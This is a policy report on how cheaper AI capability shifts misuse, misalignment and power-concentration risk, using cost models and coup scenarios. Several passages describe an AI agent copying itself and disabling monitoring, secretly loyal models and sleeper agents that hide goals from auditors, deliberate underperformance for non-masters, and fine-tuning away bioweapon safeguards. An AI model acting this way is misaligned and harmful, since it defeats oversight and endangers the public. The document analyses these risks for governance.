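# How cheap AI capability changes the balance of misuse, misalignment and power-concentration risks

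## What cheap capability means and the three risks it affects

Artificial intelligence (AI) capability is cheap when many actors can afford to train, obtain or run a system of a given ability. Its price largely determines who has it. As long as a dangerous ability costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a government has only a few companies to watch, and it worries about what they might do with a power that nobody else holds. If a small firm can pay for the same ability, it becomes hard for anyone to keep a monopoly on it or to deny it to people who would use it to kill. People who work on AI risk disagree about how far this prospect should change their priorities, partly because they don't distinguish between several things that might get cheaper.

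### How developers make, run and copy a model

This report concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Each model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output misses its target. During inference, the finished model uses its weights to answer a user's question.

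Both stages use compute, the computing work of specialised chips, but in very different amounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the first stage of training as weeks or months of work on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It estimates that the compute to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) costs about $500 million. A cluster of only a few chips is enough to run the trained model, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out. But newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, so a user who spends more on inference can often get a better answer from the same weights.

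Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which scores higher on a range of tests than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Nobody knows the general rate of improvement precisely, and the estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. If chip prices stayed constant, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall to about $1.2 million in four years at the low end of that range, and in roughly thirteen months at the high end.

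An actor can also skip most of the training. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The method can work even when the teacher's weights are secret, because outputs are enough. But it needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. The other shortcut is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify on their own hardware. Barnett puts the leading ones at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor users or cut them off, as the developer of a closed model can, and cannot recall the copies.

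### Three things that can become cheap

Suppose a bakery spends a year of failed batches developing a new kind of loaf. A neighbour who gets the recipe can bake one the same afternoon, but supplying a whole city every morning would still take ovens, flour and vans. The leaked recipe makes copying the loaf much cheaper, but it doesn't change the cost of inventing the next loaf or supplying the city.

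AI has the same three costs: originating a capability that no system has yet had, reproducing one that somebody has already shown to be possible, and running many copies at once. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor who learns from the frontier what works could therefore replicate the result for a fraction of the original outlay. (The estimate covers one company in one year and rests on press reports, so the one-tenth share is a rough guide.)

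The price of one answer can fall while the total bill rises for serving millions of users or running millions of AI workers. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press figures that Epoch AI uses. The company has since committed roughly $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's count.

### Decoupling, and the view that the largest budget wins

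For most of the past decade, whoever spent the most on compute was likely to have the best model. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the assumptions built on this the "Big Compute" paradigm. This paradigm suits regulators because few companies can compete, the size of a training run gives advance warning of what a model may be able to do, and big clusters of chips are hard to hide. Kembery contrasts it with a "Proliferation" paradigm of small, modifiable and often open-weight models, which people can train without anyone noticing. Decoupling is a weakening of the link between the compute an actor uses and the capability it gets, because algorithms matter more. It would move the field from the first paradigm to the second.

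Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how strong the link is. They took 809 language models with release dates between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted an equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In simplified form:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

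The 0.79 means that ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% correct to about 69%. The period effect captures methods that the whole field shares, which reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.5 over the roughly two years of data. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, largely because the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, far outweighing the other factors. But below the frontier, the least compute any major developer needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50.

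Capability can thus become cheap without decoupling. A shared improvement in algorithms multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor, so the cost of entry falls while the ranking by budget stays the same. Decoupling would require either that extra compute stop improving capability or that actors differ as much in efficiency as they do in spending. Mertens and colleagues found up to 61-fold differences in efficiency among developers of smaller models, but they counted only the compute used to train each model itself. A developer that distils from someone else's expensive teacher model looks efficient on that measure, so some of the measured difference probably reflects the compute used to train the teacher. The study's data also end before much of the recent progress in reasoning models.

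Some evidence suggests that better algorithms favour well-resourced developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale, so developers at the compute frontier see improvements of tens of thousands of times, while small ones see far less. Training spread over many sites could help leading companies get around local energy limits, but it could also let outsiders pool their chips, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets newcomers reach a given capability, and the performance effect gives those already spending heavily more capability. The balance between the two has to be modelled separately.

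### Cryptography as a precedent

States have lost control of a strategic technology before because it became cheap. Until the 1970s, government spies held "a monopoly in practice if not in law" on cryptography, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. Then academic researchers published their own methods, and by the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run them. The United States still classed encryption as a munition. It began to relax its export controls in 1996, according to Hagemann, writing for the Niskanen Center, and by the turn of the millennium it had also stopped pushing for domestic control. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* notes that software now encrypts internet traffic without its users being aware of it.

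The encryption precedent supports the idea that a state cannot easily hold on to a capability that consists of information and runs on common hardware, but it is a poor guide to the consequences. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, so its spread made most people safer, even if it made the intelligence services' work harder, whereas a model that can help design a drug may also help design a poison. Encryption also reached a level that was good enough. A citizen with a sound program in 1995 could keep a secret from opponents with far bigger computers, but the AI frontier keeps moving, and last year's capability in many hands may be little protection against this year's in a few. Finally, as Barnett stresses, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, which gives governments a physical point of control that they never had over personal computers.

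### Misuse, misalignment and concentrated power

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause large harm. Suppose a group that wants to release a pathogen downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a small set of examples) until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and then uses it to work out why certain laboratory steps keep failing. Downloading and fine-tuning a model in this way is already ordinary practice. Models may also be able to help with the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Fine-tuning can remove such safeguards once the weights are public.

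Misalignment is the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, so it can cause harm even if nobody means any. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A far more capable agent could have the same flaw, along with access to cloud servers and permission to run code. If a developer in a hurry skipped the tests that might have revealed the flaw, the agent could copy itself elsewhere or disable monitoring that would keep it from its goal, and regaining control could be extremely difficult or impossible.

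Power-concentration risk is the risk that AI lets a person, company or state gain power that nobody else can check. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse illegitimate orders. A leader with AI systems that can do their work no longer needs their consent. Scenario studies of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses such systems to seize a state, start from this premise.

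The three risks overlap. A coup is also a deliberate harm, and a malicious person might instruct a system to escape human control. The distinction is still useful because the risks depend on capability in different ways. Misuse depends heavily on absolute capability, or what a system can do, because an attacker with a working pathogen is dangerous whatever tools everyone else has. A would-be dictator has to overpower people who have AI of their own, so power concentration depends on relative capability, the gap between one actor's systems and everyone else's.

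### The reweighting claim

The strongest form of the claim is that better algorithms will soon put any given level of AI ability, including dangerous levels, within reach of a great many actors. On this view, the risk of concentrated power falls, because a lead that competitors erase within months is a poor basis for seizing a state. The risk of misuse rises because one malicious actor is enough for a catastrophe, and the risk of misalignment rises because one careless developer is enough. Governments and funders should therefore shift a substantial part of their effort from preventing monopoly to stopping attackers, raising the standards of minor developers, and building societal resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm by AI systems whose existence it cannot prevent.

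The phrase "a single one is enough" can be expressed as a probability. If each of N holders independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is, for illustration, one in a thousand, that probability is about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with a thousand. But p is unlikely to stay the same as N grows. Newcomers may be less careful than the first five, which would raise p, and defenders may have had years to prepare by the time the thousandth arrives, which would lower it.

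The claim therefore holds only if attack stays ahead of defence. In an offence-dominant field, attack remains cheaper or faster even when both sides have the same tools, so everyone who gains the capability adds to the danger. If defenders can use the frontier model first to repair software or stockpile treatments, the same capability does less damage once it becomes common.

It also requires leads to be too short for a leader to use them to gain power. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year. But a year may be plenty for a leader that is ready to act at once or whose systems speed up its own research. The results of Mertens and colleagues also give no reason to expect that actors with small budgets will take the lead at the frontier.

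The balance of risks also depends on which cost falls. An attacker may need only one copy of an AI model that gives good scientific advice, while a regime that wants to replace its civil service and army with AI needs an immense number of copies working all day. If reproducing a capability becomes cheap but running it at large scale does not, misuse risk rises and power-concentration risk stays roughly where it was. That would justify spending more to prevent misuse, but not spending less to prevent power concentration.

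Finally, the claim assumes that capability will spread. Barnett accepts that costs are falling but concludes that governments should act before they fall further. The regime he describes would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes models more efficient. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. A regime strict enough to work might do more against misuse and misalignment than any amount of resilience, but it would also let a few governments decide who may train which models.

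## A model of falling costs: absolute capability and relative lead

Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. These figures come from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, in which Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that falling costs need not hurt the biggest spenders, because the improvements that bring newcomers up to the leaders' old level also let the leaders advance further.

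### Two effects of one improvement

The argument was first made about data rather than money. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. It models performance as a function f of the amount of data d, which always rises but eventually rises more slowly. Better efficiency replaces f(d) with f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d, so everybody's data works as if there were more of it. Any given performance then takes less data (the access effect), and any given amount of data yields more performance (the performance effect). Both effects describe the same shift of the curve. The obvious guess that firms with little data would catch up with firms that had a lot is therefore only partly right, because firms with a lot of data gain too.

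Pilz and colleagues put money in the place of data. A developer's budget i buys an amount of compute that depends on hardware prices, f_h, and algorithms turn this compute into performance, f_a:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms improve every year, so the same budget buys more performance. "Performance" here means a direct technical measurement, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing a working program. Capabilities may appear quite suddenly once performance passes a threshold.

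*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, gives an example with three actors on fixed budgets: a large investor, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". After one round of efficiency gains, only the large investor can. The smaller company can after a second round, and the individual can after a third, by which time the large investor is well past X. The paper then applies the example to dangerous capabilities. When the smaller company reaches dangerous capability X, the leader already has Y, which is more dangerous. Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many others the "critical period", because governments and the leader can use it to prepare.

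The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. Leaders also keep methods to themselves. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023, so rivals have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the method, or rediscover it. Even published methods may help richer developers more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that improve efficiency more at larger scale: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language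 models, and a better balance between model size and training data. That share is measured on a logarithmic scale and relies partly on extrapolation.

The third assumption errs the other way, since a small actor can download a model that it could never have trained.

### Ceilings, races and entrenched winners

Leaders lose their advantage when there is nothing left to gain. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them very little since. Even if a model can still improve, the improvement may not be useful. For example, a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands doesn't benefit from understanding rare words better. In such cases the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller actors catch up.

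The leader may stay dominant even after it loses its technical lead. While ahead, it may have built its model into products that are hard for customers to leave, or used its early profits to expand until no competitor could match its costs. Pilz and colleagues call these winner-takes-all effects.

Zero-sum competition makes even a tiny lead valuable. A trading firm whose model reacts slightly sooner than its rivals' takes the whole profit on a trade. Tucker and colleagues point out that where only rank counts, an efficiency gain shared by all competitors doesn't change the outcome. Large firms may also gain more from an equal improvement. If a better recommendation algorithm makes every customer 5% more active, the firm with the most customers earns the most from it.

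### An illustration with numbers

How long the critical period lasts and how far ahead the leader is are separate questions, and a simple formula shows why. It is only an illustration, which nobody has fitted to data. Let a developer's performance after t years be

performance = t ln g + a ln I

Here I is its budget, g is the yearly gain in efficiency, and a is the return to compute, meaning how much performance rises when the budget is multiplied by a given factor. Because of the natural logarithm, ln, each multiplication by the same factor adds the same amount to performance. Test results roughly follow this pattern. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, every tenfold increase in compute added the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer.

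Now give two developers the same g and different budgets, I₁ for the leader and I₂ for the follower. The efficiency term cancels when one subtracts the follower's performance from the leader's:

leader's advantage = a ln(I₁/I₂)

The follower gains ln g a year, so the time it needs to reach the leader's present level is

follower's delay = a ln(I₁/I₂) / ln g

Suppose the leader spends $500 million on a training run, about what Bengio and colleagues estimate for the current frontier, and the follower spends $5 million. The ratio of their spending is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. The values of g below span the range of yearly efficiency estimates that Barnett collected.

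| Yearly efficiency gain g | Advantage, a = 1 | Delay, a = 1 | Advantage, a = ½ | Delay, a = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.2 years | 2.3 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 | 2.6 years | 2.3 | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 4.6 | 1.1 years | 2.3 | 0.6 years |

Going from the slowest progress to the fastest cuts the follower's delay to about a quarter but doesn't change the leader's advantage in performance. A leader whose rival is 1.1 years behind at g = 60 is exactly as far ahead in performance as one whose rival is 4.2 years behind at g = 3, and it stays that far ahead for as long as it keeps improving. This is a problem for the claim that rapid catch-up makes a monopoly harmless, because the follower only reaches the level the leader used to be at.

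The leader does have less time to pause when efficiency improves quickly. At g = 3 it could halt for four years before the follower caught up, but at g = 60 for little more than one. Time spent on safety therefore uses up a larger share of its lead, and Pilz and colleagues expect the gap to narrow if frontier companies put safety ahead of capability. Faster improvement also leaves less time to prepare for misuse. A health ministry, for example, would have about one year instead of four to get ready for a dangerous capability.

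Halving a, the return to compute, halves both the advantage and the delay, as the table shows. There is a catch, though. In the formula, better algorithms raise performance by ln g a year whatever the value of a, whereas most published estimates measure how far the compute for a fixed performance falls. If g is measured in that way, performance is a(t ln g + ln I), and the delay is simply ln(I₁/I₂)/ln g. Halving a then still halves the advantage but leaves the follower 4.2 years behind at g = 3, because algorithmic progress has become less valuable along with compute. (With a = 1 the two versions agree, so the first half of the table stands either way.)

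Faster efficiency gains alone shorten the warning before misuse but leave the leader's advantage intact. While budgets and access to methods stay the same, a monopoly on performance weakens only if additional compute starts to improve performance less or if performance reaches a ceiling.

### Whether the lead lasts

There is a serious argument that compute will indeed buy less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer, which spends $1,000 on training every year, with one that starts at the same sum and multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8. The measure is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

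loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. At first, the developer that spends more pulls ahead. With these values, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then narrows. After twenty years it is about 6% of its peak, even though one developer is by then spending more than ten billion times as much as the other. Nobody could spend that much, but the calculation shows how strong the diminishing returns are. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the gap is wide a "governance window". During this window, regulators have few developers to watch and careful developers can work out safety procedures, but a small group can also use the time to accumulate power.

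Loss is an odd measure to care about, however. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares all three of those authors, shows that whether the gap closes depends on how performance is measured. The gap always closes eventually if the measure has an upper limit. Without a limit, it closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. The formula in the illustration uses a single logarithm, so a leader that multiplied its budget by 3.6 every year would add about 1.3 to its advantage each year indefinitely.

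The paper gives the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to give an agent the longest job it can do at a tolerable risk of failure, and for this engineer the expensive model stays better.

In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, whether the leader's advantage shrinks depends on how it is measured. A hundredfold compute advantage adds 1.58 to the log-odds of a correct answer, so if the follower gets 50% of questions right, the leader gets about 83%. Once shared progress has lifted the follower to 95%, the leader is at about 99%, and the gap has shrunk from 33 points to four. But Tucker and colleagues note that a system with success rate p completes p/(1 − p) tasks on average before its first mistake, so going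 from 99% to 99.9% raises the number from 99 to 999. By that measure, the follower at 95% completes 19 tasks and the leader about 92. The ratio is nearly five to one, the same as when the follower scored 50%, so a leader that needs long chains of unsupervised work to succeed keeps its full advantage.

Converging test scores are weak evidence of converging power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on one open-ended scale. They treat each score as an S-shaped function of the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, so two models that are both far above a test get nearly the same score, however much they differ. Even on the open-ended scale, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, when the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. But several of the companies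 behind those models have enormous budgets, so this is better evidence about competition among well-funded developers than about the prospects of those with little money.

Fogelson and colleagues expect concentration in some fields and diffusion in others. That seems right, but their theorems concern the very long run. Even on a measure where the gap eventually closes, it may widen first, and that earlier period may be the one that matters.

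### Leaked algorithms and released weights

The formula also helps with a distinction that Scott Alexander drew in August 2026, in a closing note to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to be open about its work. He writes that the objectors did not yet know how much compute would matter, and imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier developer. Today people who download a model can use it but, in his view, cannot improve on it.

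In the formula's terms, the critics of 2016 had in mind a world where a is close to zero, so that budget hardly matters and leaking an algorithm eliminates the leader's entire lead. With a = 1, a leak reduces the lead by much less. If the leader has a secret method that triples its efficiency, its hundredfold budget advantage becomes equivalent to a three-hundredfold one, which at g = 3 adds exactly one year to the follower's delay. A leak would remove that year, leaving a delay of 4.2 years.

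Released weights give the recipient the model's existing capabilities without delay, but not the budget or methods to build its successor. Recipients can train the model further, so Alexander goes a little too far in saying that users can't improve it. A free model resembles a form of efficiency that Tucker and colleagues describe, in which everyone receives a fixed extra amount of data instead of having their own amount multiplied. If the follower starts from weights that cost $100 million to train and adds its own $5 million as if continuing the same run (a generous assumption), the leader's budget is about 4.8 times the follower's effective budget, and the leader's advantage falls from 4.6 to 1.6. The follower has this benefit only as long as someone keeps releasing recent models.

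The two kinds of openness affect the risks differently. A leaked training method hardly helps a terrorist without a data centre, but it may greatly help a rival company or state, which weakens a monopoly. Released weights help the terrorist immediately, but they do less to stop the leader from building something better the next year, unless rivals can build on them.

### Absolute and relative capability

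Misuse risk depends mostly on absolute capability because many harmful tasks have a fixed standard of success. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do such a task reliably, further improvement may add little to the danger. Efficiency gains will eventually make it possible to meet any such standard on a small budget. As long as a rival's efficiency keeps improving, restricting its compute only delays when it meets the standard.

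Whether an actor can dominate other people depends on its capability relative to theirs. Fogelson and colleagues mention that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. The same phone would lose to a stronger engine, so it gives its owner power over people who play unaided but not over people who have better machines. Similarly, a government could use a model well behind the frontier to control citizens who have no AI. Competition among half a dozen companies would do little for those citizens unless they, or courts and officials willing to protect them, get some of the capability.

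The logarithm in the illustration describes the quality of a single model, but the number of copies an actor can run rises in direct proportion to its spending. If every model reached the same ceiling, no actor would have a better model than its opponent, but one with a hundred times the budget could still run a hundred times as many copies. Pilz and colleagues count this in favour of defence, since a large developer could use many copies against attackers, but a would-be ruler could use the copies just as well.

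Cyber attack is only partly a matter of absolute capability. Exploiting a known, unrepaired software flaw is a fixed task, but a defender with a better model may find and repair the flaw first. The repair then has to take less time than the critical period. Suppose a hospital needs two years to replace a vulnerable system. With a = 1, it finishes in time if g is 3 or 6 but not if g is 60, although the best defensive model is equally far ahead of the attacker's in all three cases. The hospital also benefits from that model only if it uses it, which is why Tucker and colleagues list the adoption of defensive measures among the factors that decide whether misuse rises. If the defender responds during the attack, relative capability matters again, because the outcome depends on each side's speed and ability to adapt.

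The risk from pathogens comes closer to depending only on absolute capability. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A better model can propose a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients while the disease spreads. Controls on laboratory equipment and screening of customers' orders by DNA synthesis companies are more dependable barriers, and neither requires a lead in AI.

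Alexander is less worried, because he expects a warning. He expects AI to make a biological attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks a government that has seen two people die in an AI-assisted anthrax mailing will act at once. He concedes that attempts are so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody may try a smaller attack before much deadlier ones become possible. This concession matters more the faster efficiency improves, because the same gains that shorten the follower's delay also shorten the time in which a small attack could serve as a warning.

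## Scenario studies of seized power and of mass harm

Nobody has yet used AI to take over a country or start a pandemic, so any comparison of the two dangers has to rely largely on scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how an event could happen. A good scenario shows that every step is possible, that somebody has a reason to take it, and that the obvious obstacles wouldn't stop them. It also shows which steps are essential to a plot, and so where a government could interrupt it.

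A scenario can't show how likely the danger is. If a plot has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, the whole plot has about a 17% chance of succeeding. Every further step lowers that chance, although extra detail usually makes a story more convincing. But it would also be wrong to dismiss a danger because one version of it is far-fetched, since there may be many other routes to the same result.

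### An army that obeys one person

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. All of those coups needed human soldiers, whereas they consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace an army.

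Three things would then make a coup easier: AI systems that openly obey one leader ("singular loyalty"), systems that do so secretly, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use. In the paper's military example, no one is planning a coup at first. Officials hurry to buy robots that can replace soldiers because tension with a rival power is rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. Their developers train them to obey both him and the law, but never settle which takes priority if the two conflict. When he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

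In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why plotters don't need the whole army to seize power. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters who capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them can therefore succeed with a tenth of the forces, as long as the remaining soldiers don't know how many of their comrades object. Robots could make this easier still, because if 10% of them obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would meet no resistance.

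Automation would also help a junta stay in power. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who returned the country to a more democratic system because discontent was so widespread. A regime with capable AI workers might not have to give up power in this way.

Cheap capability doesn't prevent any of this and may hasten it. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, which mass production could bring below $1. At that price even a poor autocracy could afford an automated police force. Davidson worries that if Western companies refused to supply such regimes, China would eventually sell them its own systems, so refusing would only delay the problem. If a good enough open-weight model is available, an autocrat can download it without needing a seller.

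Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, objected that other people could use powerful AI to stop the coup. Davidson replied that the government controls the hardware. Its opponents may have an equally good model, but they can't install it on the army's robots, and the model has no legal authority to act inside the state. Competition among AI companies doesn't break the head of state's monopoly on command in this scenario. Forethought therefore recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI for a coup, for example by requiring several officers to approve large operations. It also recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers, which cheap capability makes easier by increasing the number of suppliers.

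### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while pursuing someone else's aims. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to create one. In its scenario, he first replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then orders them to build a next generation that is secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, one of which eventually designs software for the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 the deception was still crude and easy to discover.

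Auditors may miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the company's, but they will have better tools if near-frontier models are cheap. Time also helps them. Davidson points out that a model might pass every test at its release and fail one invented five years later, so a plotter would have to make sure that nobody could ever run new tests on the stored weights. That would be impossible with an open-weight model, since thousands of people may have kept a copy. But Forethought also wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the record of changes to the code, all of which a company can withhold however cheap AI becomes.

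On the other hand, each new developer could also insert a hidden loyalty, and auditors may not have time to check them all. But a hidden loyalty in an obscure model is harmless to the state until some institution relies on that model, and an army has hundreds of systems that work together in complicated ways. Davidson thinks it may be very hard for a company's general-purpose model to gain control of all of them, especially if contractors check the designs. It would be harder still if a rival company supplied half the army. Cheap capability probably makes it less likely that one company secretly controls a whole army, but makes many smaller infiltrations more likely. No one has measured either effect.

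Filan suggested that a company able to train a model to hide its loyalty from others might also be deterred by the worry that the model is hiding its own aims from the company. Davidson was only partly convinced, because the company could train the model to pass the auditors' tests while holding back harder tests that the model had never practised. He conceded that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to put its systems in charge of an army, which would also slow a coup. If the company misjudged the model, the coup might still succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself.

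### Exclusive access

The argument from cheap capability is strongest against the third factor. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the abilities that help with seizing power, "different actors could keep each other in check". A legislature with a good strategic adviser could spot a president's manoeuvre, and a rival company could examine a suspicious model. Forethought still expects access to become more concentrated, but cheap capability affects some of its reasons much more than others.

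Frontier training runs keep getting more expensive, so fewer companies can afford them. Better algorithms help followers, but they don't necessarily reduce the leader's advantage, as the model of falling costs showed. The first company whose AI can do its own AI research may also improve so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in capability. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them.

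Governments may also merge the leading projects into one. Forethought expects them to consider this as they become more worried about terrorists and rival states obtaining powerful systems. The easier models are to copy, the stronger the case for keeping the best ones inside a single state project. The officials who run it could then gain the exclusive access that the spread of AI capability was supposed to prevent.

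Access to AI can also narrow within a company. In 2025, ordinary employees at AI companies could use models with few safeguards before the public could. Once AI does the research, a company may need few of those employees, and its executives could demand unrestricted use for themselves. Several such companies would be safer than one because they could watch each other, but Forethought sees a serious risk even if they are equally capable.

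Finally, copying a model doesn't give someone the data centres to run it at scale. Forethought estimates that if AI were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working five times as many hours as a person. A rival with the same model and a thousandth of the chips could run between one and ten million copies, enough to audit the larger company's software but not to match its capacity to run a country. Forethought therefore wants its safeguards to apply even where many people have the model but few have the compute to get the most from it.

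The three factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to a highly capable AI system can ask it how to persuade the army to buy obedient robots, or have it plant loyalties in other systems that nobody else's tools can find. Openly obedient systems inside a company can build secretly loyal ones. A secretly loyal system can recreate exclusive access by doing its best work for its master and deliberately worse work for everyone else. So even if cheap capability gives people the same model, they may not get the same help from it.

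Wider access breaks some of these links, but Davidson thinks a head of state could carry out a coup with singular loyalty alone. He finds it much less clear that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army or government. Wider access therefore does the most to reduce the risk of a company or secret project outpacing everyone else, and the least to reduce the risk from an elected leader who openly automates the army.

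Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups above terrorists' use of AI for biological or cyber attacks, though he says he hasn't thought about the comparison in depth. He reasons that many people want power, and that those best placed to seize it will already control powerful AI. By contrast, he thinks very few people want to kill everyone, and nearly all powerful people have an interest in stopping them. The scenario that points the other way starts from the question of whether even very few such people are too many.

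### Destruction within reach of small groups

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because any inventive student could have rediscovered the method. Governments couldn't have removed every pane of glass either. Within a few years, extortionists, fanatics and people who wanted to see what would happen might have destroyed hundreds of cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom attributes this to luck, which he doubts will hold for every future invention.

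His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

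This kind of vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to cause destruction and how severe the destruction is. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same five people could make a biological agent that kills billions in a year's work, he thinks civilisation would probably not last long. Experiments are needed to find out whether cheap AI can make a hard task moderately easy.

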